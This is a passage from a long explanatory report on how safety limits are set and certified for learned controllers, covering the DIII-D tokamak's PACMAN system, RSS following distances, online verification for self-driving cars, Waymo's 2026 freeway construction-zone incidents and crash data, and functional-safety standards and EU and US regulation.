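| Shape density and rotation across the plasma | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 20 ms |

Only the first experiment used reinforcement learning to choose the commands. One learned model selected one of three others based on the state of the plasma, and the selected model set the power of the microwaves and of two groups of neutral beams (streams of fast atoms that heat the plasma). Ordinary code divided the requested beam power among the individual beams. The team had trained the controller on a simulator before using it on the machine.

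The tearing-mode experiment instead combined a learned predictor with simple written rules. When the predicted probability of a tearing mode passed 10%, the first microwave source turned toward the region where the instability would form. At 20%, the second source followed, and so on. A smoothing filter kept a single bad reading from moving the mirrors that aim the microwaves.

Suppose the filter adds 10% of the newest prediction to 90% of the previous smoothed value. One false reading of 40% in a series of 5% readings raises the smoothed value to 8.5%, so no mirror moves. If the probability really has risen to 40%, the next cycle brings the value to 11.7% and the first source changes its aim. The filter delays the response by one cycle, up to 10 milliseconds. The model predicts tearing modes about 200 milliseconds ahead, and a mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to have an effect, which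 leaves enough time for this delay.

### Fixed limits and conflicting commands

The output block applies a minimum and a maximum to each command before sending it. These limits cover gas-valve voltages, beam power, microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in coils that adjust the magnetic field. Most of them repeat limits further down in the control system. PACMAN sends its commands to mid-level programs, which can reject a request for too much beam power. The mid-level programs pass the commands to low-level programs that calculate voltages for the hardware.

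In the wave-suppression experiment, the controller also had a limit on how fast beam power could change. It calculated the change as

change in power = K × (target wave strength − measured wave strength)

where the experimenter chose K. With K = 5 megawatts, a target of 0.2 and a measurement of 0.6, it would ask for 2 megawatts less. If the beams were at 3 megawatts and their minimum was 2, the limit would stop them at 2. If the power could change by at most 0.25 megawatts per cycle, getting there would take four cycles, or about 20 milliseconds.

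Experimenters can choose targets, gains such as K, and which controllers run in each phase of a pulse. They have less freedom to adjust the machine-safety limits, which the paper describes as hard-coded in the reinforcement-learning experiment. Rothstein and colleagues do not state who picked the numbers, but their description of the control room suggests that the teams responsible for the equipment set the lowest-level limits, while physics operators decide whether an experimenter's request is acceptable.

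The team included the final limits to "guarantee that no bad actuator commands will be executed". They guarantee this only if "bad" means outside a permitted range. The ranges form a specified set, in Walter and colleagues' sense. Full microwave power may be harmless in one plasma and destabilise another, but it is within the limits in both cases. The limits protect the hardware from excessive commands, while the controllers have to keep the plasma stable.

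Controllers in PACMAN cannot communicate with each other, which would allow them to run in parallel later but also means that two of them may output different settings for the same equipment. If one outputs 6 megawatts of beam power and another outputs 8, the output block sends neither command and informs the operators, even if both values are within the limits. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive and suggest that one controller could instead set a base level and another could add a small correction.

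### When a measurement fails

The input block checks whether calculations have converged, values are physically possible (a negative temperature fails, for example) and readings are recent enough. If a measurement fails a check, any controller that needs it calculates no command in that cycle. Staff can see which measurement failed and repair it before the next pulse.

These checks catch missing or absurd data more easily than believable errors. A temperature reading that is 10% too high is still positive and recent, so it would pass. A stuck sensor, like those in the cooling plants discussed earlier, can also pass because it can keep sending an old value in new messages.

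Sending no command is not always safe either, as Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s on the dry floor, when a sensor fails, so the controller sends no command and the cart coasts. After one second it is 6 m away and can still stop, but after two it is 2 m away and needs 4 m to stop. A fallback controller would have braked when the sensor failed. The equivalent for a tokamak would be a prepared sequence that shuts the plasma down gently, which the team mentions as a future option.

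PACMAN also leaves some dangers to faster systems. The plasma can move vertically out of control in less than a millisecond, before a single PACMAN cycle finishes. Even with another limit in the output block, the commands would arrive too late.

### Months and milliseconds

The old 15-minute interval between valve adjustments at Yokkaichi is as long as 45,000 PACMAN cycles. This difference in speed largely determines what people can contribute to safety. An operator at the column can look at an odd valve movement, phone a colleague and still switch off the controller in time. At DIII-D, people have to write the response to a fault before the pulse begins and review what happened once the pulse is over.

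The permitted commands also change faster at DIII-D than at a chemical plant. Chemical companies usually put a new operating limit through a written review called *management of change*, in which engineers consider how it affects the rest of the plant. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller went through six months of operator review before it could move a valve. At DIII-D, a controller may have its full range of commands in one cycle and none in the next because a measurement failed. The controllers in use may also change between phases of the pulse. The profile controller receives the equipment's limits as an input, so it can plan within them instead of relying on the output block to reduce its commands.

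The learned models on the tokamak can change quickly too. Installing the first one took months, but the second took only a couple of days, and Rothstein described replacing a model from one week to the next. This speed is reasonable for a research machine, partly because the final limits do not depend on how a model works. It would be harder to justify at a continuously running chemical plant, where a bad model could affect production for days.

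### Missing counts and missing projects

The Yokkaichi and DIII-D accounts both describe systems that worked, and they come mostly from people with an interest in that outcome. Yokogawa sells the algorithm, ENEOS is its customer, and Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support. Rothstein and colleagues built the software they describe. These interests affect which figures reach the public, but they don't make the figures wrong, and plant staff know things that no outsider could measure.

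The most useful missing figure is the number of commands that the limits changed. Removing the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi would be reckless if they had blocked one command in ten, but if they had never blocked any, they would be untested in service. Bedei and colleagues published this kind of figure for their engine, but neither account of Yokkaichi includes one, or the number of recommendations that operators rejected during the six-month review. The PACMAN paper does not report how many commands conflicted, how many the final limits cut back, or how many cycles had no command.

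Records of near misses would help for the same reason. Two columns could both run for four years without an accident, even if the level in one reached the alarm five times a year and the level in the other never left its normal range. The first column would be much closer to an accident, and its engineers would need to find out whether the learned controller was responsible.

Failed projects are even harder to find. If 20 plants tried a learned controller, 15 gave up, and only the other five issued press releases, the public would see five successes and no failures. Companies have little reason to announce that a controller never left the simulator or that operators kept switching it off. Research papers can have a similar gap. Rothstein and colleagues present their five experiments as some of PACMAN's successful applications and list four others they count as successes, but don't say how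 many attempts there were in total.

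## Public roads: driving rules, permitted conditions and incidents

Failures of driverless cars are easier to find than abandoned projects in chemical plants, because American developers have to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. These cars operate under two separate specifications. Driving rules determine which manoeuvres are safe in the nearby traffic at a given moment. The *operational design domain* sets the conditions under which the car may drive itself, such as the type of road, the weather and the speed.

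### A safe following distance

A car following another faces much the same problem as the cart and the wall, except that the obstacle is also moving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate the distance the following car needs to keep. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses common-sense driving rules mathematically. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

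Suppose the following car drives at v_r and the car in front at v_f. The calculation assumes this worst case:

1. The car in front suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the model allows for, and stops after v_f²/(2b_f) metres.
2. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond. In that time it may still be accelerating at up to a, so it covers up to v_rρ + aρ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
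3. It then brakes at b_r until it stops, which takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) metres.

The required distance is what the following car covers minus what the car in front covers:

d_min = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Under the model's assumptions, the following car brakes more gently than the car in front, so the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

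In this example, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The following car covers 26 m before it brakes and 91.1 m while braking, and the car in front stops within 39.1 m, so the required distance is about 78 m. The table shows how this distance changes with each assumption.

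| Assumption changed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1 m |
| Own braking is 3 m/s² | 108.4 m |
| Response time is 0.5 s | 58.2 m |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 85.9 m |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 130.1 m |

RSS uses this distance to define a safe action set. While the gap is at least d_min, the car may accelerate at up to a. Once the gap falls below d_min, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car never reverses or brakes harder than b_f.

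When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each one and applies the lowest. This works because no rule requires the car to speed up. A rule that did, for instance when another car approached fast from behind, could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front, much as the rules in the cooling plant conflicted.

Two cars driving towards each other in one lane both have to brake, so the model adds their stopping distances. At 10 m/s each, with the same response time and acceleration, and braking at 4 m/s², they need 58 m between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions.

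### Who chooses the numbers

The formula does not specify a value for how hard the car in front might brake. The following car cannot measure the other car's brakes, so somebody has to choose a limit. If the limit is too low, a real car may exceed it and the proof no longer applies. If it is infinite, the following car must treat every car in front as stationary, which requires a distance of 117 m in the example and makes normal traffic flow impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these parameters, possibly with different values for wet roads, ice and snow.

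Regulators have so far set few of these values. IEEE (2022), an engineering standards body, cites two examples in slides presenting its standard IEEE 2846. A German rule lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider in several common situations. For example, the model needs a maximum for how hard a vehicle ahead might brake, and limits on such things as the walking speed of a pedestrian who is crossing. The standard gives these limits as symbols without values and requires them to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Two developers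 could both follow the standard while one assumes the lead car brakes at up to 6 m/s² and the other assumes 10 m/s², which would give distances of 65 and 86 m in the example.

Pedestrians' movements are harder to bound than those of cars. Studies that IEEE reviewed report an average speed of 1.5 m/s at one type of crosswalk and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection. A person 4 m from the car's path would reach it in 2.7 seconds at the lower speed and 0.3 seconds at the higher one. A car that allowed for the higher speed everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

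A later guide, IEEE (2024), describes how developers can find suitable values and update them as a situation develops. IEEE's working group states that the original standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that following it does not guarantee overall safety. For example, if the following car in the table does not detect that the road is wet and keeps only the 78 m needed on a dry road, it could hit the stopped car in front at about 14 m/s.

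### Legal safety

No car can rule out every collision. On a motorway with cars on all sides, for example, it cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) instead aim for *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

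Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), explains how software can check this while the car is driving. It repeats these steps:

1. It uses reachability analysis to calculate every position that other road users could occupy at each future moment if they drove or walked legally, allowing for measurement errors.
2. It searches for a *fail-safe trajectory*, which branches off from the car's planned route, avoids all those positions and ends somewhere the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a suitable place to stop.
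3. If it finds one, the car may follow its plan up to the branching point, and the software checks the next part of the plan in the meantime.
4. If it finds none, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous check.

This is a form of shielding that computes a new backup for each situation instead of using a fixed one.

For example, another car travelling at 10 m/s where the limit is 14 m/s might be able to brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 4 m/s². It could then legally be anywhere from 6 to 26 m ahead of its present position after two seconds, and from 6 to 54 m ahead after four. Such ranges can soon block all the free space, so a check of the whole planned route would often reject it. A short fail-safe trajectory is much easier to find. The ranges also depend on the driver obeying the speed limit. A driver who ignored it and kept accelerating could be 72 m ahead after four seconds,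 well outside the range that the software had ruled out for its own car.

If engineers leave out a traffic rule, the software predicts too many movements by other road users, and the car becomes more cautious. In the cooling plant, a missing rule made the controller less cautious, because the rules there limited its own actions rather than its predictions.

Pek tested the method on recordings of city traffic and in more than a hundred runs with a BMW 7 Series, some of which included simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. Because the runs took place at a fenced test site and the recorded traffic could not react to the car, the results mainly confirm that the software can apply the proof in real time. They provide little evidence about how often real drivers break the assumptions.

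### When lawful driving is dangerous

People often break traffic rules, and Scimex, a science news service, noted when the work appeared that the method works only if human drivers drive legally. For example, a car might enter a junction on a green light while another approaches the red light too fast to stop. If the prediction assumes that everyone stops at red lights, the method treats entering as safe. A careful human might have waited, even though the crash would be the other driver's fault.

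RSS partly addresses this with one of its five rules, which requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, whoever is to blame. In the 78 m example, suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². In the worst case, a following car that brakes at only the required 4 m/s² hits it at about 8 m/s. If the following car can brake at 8 m/s² and does so, it stops with about 38 m to spare. Another RSS rule requires care where visibility is limited, such as beside parked cars that could hide a child.

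Pek's method also detects when someone breaks a rule that the prediction relied on. Software could then stop assuming that this person will behave legally. Either response can prevent a crash only if the car notices the violation early enough, and neither is guaranteed to work. To guarantee safety against every illegal movement, the car would have to keep so much space around it that it could hardly drive. Legal safety is therefore a useful minimum, but collisions caused by other people's violations still injure people, so crash statistics have to count them too.

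### Where and when a car may drive

The developer proposes the operational design domain, and in California a state agency has to approve it. Under *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025), a draft from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the manufacturer names the domain in its permit application and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. A manufacturer can easily ensure this for a boundary on a map, because the car can track its position. This is much harder for conditions that the car has to detect, such as fog or a lane that workers closed an hour ago.

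The final rules followed in April 2026. According to The Robot Report, developers must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles. Developers must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, reviews passenger safety. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the updated passenger safety plan of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, for a larger area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already approved.

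The domain can also shrink at short notice. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that driverless cars must leave or avoid zones that local emergency officials temporarily close. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* gives the time limit as two minutes, during which a car travelling at 11 m/s covers 1.3 km. An electronic message can therefore keep a fleet away from a fire that burns for hours, but a car about to reach a new closure has to recognise it with its own sensors.

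The United Nations rules concern the vehicle and its manufacturer more than particular roads. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers need a safety case and a *safety management system*, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

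The UN rules rely more on this evidence than on fixed tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. The developer therefore still sets most of the numbers and has to defend them. National and local authorities decide whether to accept the evidence and which roads to open, so the UN vote did not decide whether driverless taxis could use Californian freeways.

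### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into freeway sections closed for construction. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports at least 13 cases that Waymo identified, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo paused freeway driving in May.

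In June Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving (NHTSA, 2026). In some cases the system failed to detect the closure signs, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to the regulator's account reported by Quartz (2026). From 16 June, Waymo updated the software so that cars would detect and avoid such zones (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Freeway rides later resumed, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

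The update did not solve the problem. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions", despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). From 11 November, it barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving. The restriction applies to both the company's commercial and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

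California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide. The other affected areas were Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the DMV to resume service.

A following-distance rule such as the one in RSS would not have prevented these entries. A closed stretch of freeway may have no cars on it for hundreds of metres, so the rule would let a car speed up there. The car has to recognise that the lane is closed, even though the map shows an ordinary freeway. Missing the signs is a failure of perception, but giving too much weight to other hazards is a separate fault that better sensors alone would not correct. It suggests that the software could trade the closure off against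 those hazards, as a controller does with a soft constraint.

The software update relied on each car detecting closures correctly, while the DMV's freeway ban requires only that a car identify whether it is on a freeway, which it can do with a map. The ban is therefore much more likely to keep the cars out of freeway work zones, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have been safe.

### 82% fewer injury crashes

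On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo counts the injury crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Because crash risk varies within a county, the company gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

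Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted.

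The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have been in about 404. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. These include crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind, which the Waymo car cannot prevent by keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.

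The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the rate in Austin was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covered fewer miles than Waymo's and included crashes that were less serious, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

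The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate. They are less informative about deaths, which Waymo does not report separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The data also combine many versions of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to relying on mileage because any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault. The data end in June 2026, so they include very few miles driven with the software that Waymo began installing that month.

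### Why both findings can be true

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, for both its cars and human drivers, because the company had driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. The 82% figure therefore doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways, let alone in closed sections of them.

Even if the comparison had included freeways, the entries into closures might not have changed it, because it counts injuries. A car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. If none of the 16 entries in these reports had injured anyone, the risk of an injury crash could still be as high as about 17% per entry, or one in six, at the upper 95% confidence limit.

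An average can also hide a rare but serious danger. A fleet that drove 100 million miles at Waymo's rate would have 67 injury crashes. If it also drove 10,000 miles in closed work zones and had an injury crash there every 1,000 miles, the ten extra crashes would raise its overall rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles. That would still be 80% below the human rate, even though the rate inside the work zones would be more than 250 times the human average on ordinary streets.

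Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next may still notice it, but on Highway 101 three Waymo cars drove into one. A fault like this could put several cars among road workers on the same night without changing the annual average much.

To measure how well the cars recognise closures, a regulator would need to know how many closures they encountered as well as how many they entered. Sixteen entries would be a failure rate of 1.6% if the cars had encountered 1,000 closures, but 0.016% if they had encountered 100,000. The regulator could not work out this rate from the number of injury crashes per million miles.

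## Standards and law: who must set and prove the limits

Standards and laws determine who must set each limit and who must prove it is adequate. In California, the developer of a driverless car proposes its limits and state agencies approve them. In a factory or process plant, the equipment maker, the integrator, the operating company or several of them may set the limits, and an outside assessor sometimes checks them. Compliance is poor evidence that a limit works, because a company can complete every required step and still enter the wrong braking rate.

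### From tolerable risk to a required level

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of technical report TR 5469, summarises the method. Engineers start with a *hazard analysis*, which lists what could cause harm and how likely and severe that harm would be. They then reduce each risk until it is tolerable, meaning acceptable in its context given the current state of the art. They first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risks.

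A *safety function* brings a system to a safe state or keeps it there in a specific hazardous event, for example by shutting off the feed when a column is overfilling. Its *safety integrity level* (SIL) sets a limit on how often it may fail.

| Level | Functions that rarely act: chance of failing when needed | Functions that act often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
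| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Take the distillation column with an alarm at 65%, a trip at 80% and a safe operating limit of 90%. Suppose its engineers estimate that the ordinary control system lets the level run away once in ten years, that operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and that an overflow would kill someone one time in five. Without the trip, the expected frequency of a death is

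0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 per year

or one in 500 years. If the company tolerates one in 100,000 years, the trip may fail at most 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005 of the time, or once in 200 demands. The company therefore needs a SIL 2 function, but not every SIL 2 function would do, since one that fails once in 120 demands also has that level.

The learned controller affects this calculation even though it is not part of the trip. If it ran the column closer to its limits to save steam, and the level went out of control once a year instead of once in ten, the trip could be allowed to fail at most once in 2,000 demands. The company would then need SIL 3.

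Machine builders use related standards. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by "performance level", and IEC 62061 has a parallel scheme based on safety integrity levels (SILs). An emergency-stop button counts only as a supplement to the main protection, so a designer cannot rely on someone pressing it.

### Designers and operators of process plants

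IEC 61511 applies the same method to process plants. The designers must write a specification for each safety function, including the hazard, the measurement, the trip setting, the response time and the required SIL. They must show by calculation that the chosen sensors, logic and valves can meet that SIL, and they must test the installed system before the plant starts. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project.

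The operating company must then keep the system as reliable as the calculation assumed. For a simple trip that fails without warning at a rate λ and is tested every T years, the average chance of failure on demand is about λT/2. With λ = 0.01 per year and a yearly test, this is 0.005, exactly the figure required for the column. If the company tests only every two years, the figure doubles to 0.01 and the trip misses its target, even with the equipment unchanged. Operators must also record how often the trip acts and compare this with the designers' estimate.

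IEC 61511 requires an analysis of the effects and an authorised approval before anyone changes a safety function. The engineers go back to the earliest design stage that the change affects, then update the documents, retest the system and train the staff. Suppose operators want to raise the column's trip from 80% to 85% because it sometimes stops production needlessly. The trip takes two minutes to stop the flow. A reviewer who considered only the usual rise of one point a minute would expect the level to peak at 87% and would approve the change, but at six points a minute the level would reach 97%, which is dangerous.

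A change procedure written for valves and trip settings may not cover retraining the learned controller, because retraining does not alter the trip. But the retrained controller might trigger the trip more often or let the level rise faster, and either would undermine the original calculation.

### Why learned components fit badly

When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers worried mainly about random failures, whose rates they could estimate from records of similar parts. Software brought *systematic* failures, in which every copy goes wrong under the same conditions. The standards deal with these mostly by requiring developers to write a specification, review the design and test the program against the specification.

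ISO/IEC explain that a learned function's behaviour depends more on observed data than on a specification. Engineers can specify "close the valve at 80%" in one line, but nobody can fully describe what a person looks like to a camera. Training data may lack rare but critical cases, and further training on common cases can make a model worse at the rare ones. If the function keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested.

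Operating experience cannot easily replace this evidence. By the calculation used for the Yokkaichi plant, one machine would have to run for about 342 years without a dangerous failure to show that a continuously acting function meets even the weakest SIL 2 target. A fleet would reach that total sooner, but only if every machine ran the same version in comparable conditions.

ISO and IEC published the report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Its final draft classifies AI technology by how far engineers can show that it complies with existing standards, and each use by its effect on the system. Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, they set acceptance criteria for three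 stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from it, and producing outputs. The draft also lists measures such as redundancy and a supervision function that, like a safety filter, uses constraints to keep a system within safe limits.

TR 5469 gives engineers information but does not bind them. Its successor, TS 22440, comes from a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts, according to BSI. Part 1 is to set requirements, Part 2 to give guidance and Part 3 to provide examples. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed on 10 April 2026.

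### Learning outside or inside the safety function

The argument for keeping learning outside the protection system is that the remaining proof becomes much easier. Engineers can specify a level trip briefly, test it with a simulated signal and calculate its failure rate from component data. As with a safety filter, they can then retrain the controller without recertifying the trip, as long as the trip's design allows for the worst the controller could do. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes this arrangement for cars. A learned component performs a function at the strictest automotive safety level. A simpler monitor, which engineers can verify to a lower level, detects the component's failures and triggers a switch to a safe state.

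The ISO (2022) technical report on machinery makes the same distinction. It covers machine learning that acts within specified limits, for example in packaging robots, but excludes AI in safety sensors and other safety-related controls. ENEOS likewise kept its existing alarms and interlocks when it let a learned controller move its valves.

A conventional safety function can respond only to what its sensors measure. A laser scanner stops a robot for a pallet just as it does for a person, and a distance sensor cannot detect that an empty freeway lane is closed. Where a hazard has to be recognized, requiring conventional technology may protect people less than an imperfect learned detector would, which is the best reason for certifying learned components inside the safety function.

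The lower targets are also achievable for functions that act only occasionally. If a detector passed 300 independent tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its chance of failure would be about 1%, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Certification would also depend on how the company developed the detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) addresses the development process. It builds on AMLAS, a method for assembling a safety argument at each stage of a machine-learning project, and extends it to reinforcement learning.

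The 300 tests must resemble the conditions in service, which is difficult to prove. Tests in a well-lit hall would be weak evidence of how the detector performs in a dusty one, and the company would have to repeat the tests after retraining the detector. Where a conventional sensor, such as a scanner, can detect the hazard, a safer design uses both. The learned detector slows the robot early, and the scanner stops it if the detector misses someone. The company then needs to certify only the scanner.

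### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most industrial machines, including those a company builds for its own use, but not road vehicles or machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories.

The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The control system must not let the machine or its operators change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during learning. A learned safe set could therefore adapt within the limits the manufacturer had assessed, but it could not expand to include hazardous actions.

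Additional rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

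The risk assessment must include any evolution that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale. This requirement is demanding, and when the Commission proposed the law, one of its concerns was whether manufacturers could fully assess machine-learning risks before sale (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202*, 2021).

If a learned component has self-evolving behaviour and ensures a safety function, the manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The body can examine a representative design, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single machine. When the learned component is embedded in a larger machine, only that component needs this assessment. Makers of conventional safety logic and person-detecting devices may assess their own products if they follow European standards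 that cover all the relevant requirements. Companies therefore have a financial as well as a technical reason to keep learning outside the safety function.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that could gain business from a broad definition, reads it as covering most machine learning, including controllers that no longer change after training. On a narrower reading, such a controller does not evolve, so it would not automatically need outside assessment.

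Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, but the drafting group had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

### Machinery and the AI Act

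The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the original text, these duties would have applied directly to learned safety components in machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed this overlap. The AI Act still determines which machinery systems are high-risk, but most of its duties no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must instead write requirements into the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

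EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, says this change was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, critics argue that the change temporarily leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI-specific rules for safety functions.

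That gap exists relative to the original timetable, under which all of the AI Act would have applied by August 2027. But the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the new duties will apply to machinery makers no later than to those other manufacturers. From January 2027 until then, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements protect workers.

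A company cannot avoid the high-risk class just by calling its controller an optimiser. The amended Act excludes systems used only for purposes such as performance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendment, illustrate the point with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, but one that only schedules heating is not if the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that requires outside assessment.

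### The American rule for chemical plants

The United States places the main duty at chemical plants on the employer. The process safety management standard of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, applies to sites with specified quantities of hazardous chemicals. The employer must record safe upper and lower limits for measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow, along with the consequences of going beyond them. It must review its hazard analysis at least every five years and check its own compliance at least every three. OSHA does not prescribe a SIL or require an outside body to approve a learned safety component before use.

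Before changing a chemical, technology, piece of equipment or procedure, the employer must document the technical reason, the effect on safety and the required authorisation. It may skip this review for a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification. A pump of the same type clearly qualifies. A retrained controller can move the same valves quite differently, even on the same computer, so the employer should treat it as a change unless the design specification closely limits its behaviour.

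### A heavier gripper and a new feedstock

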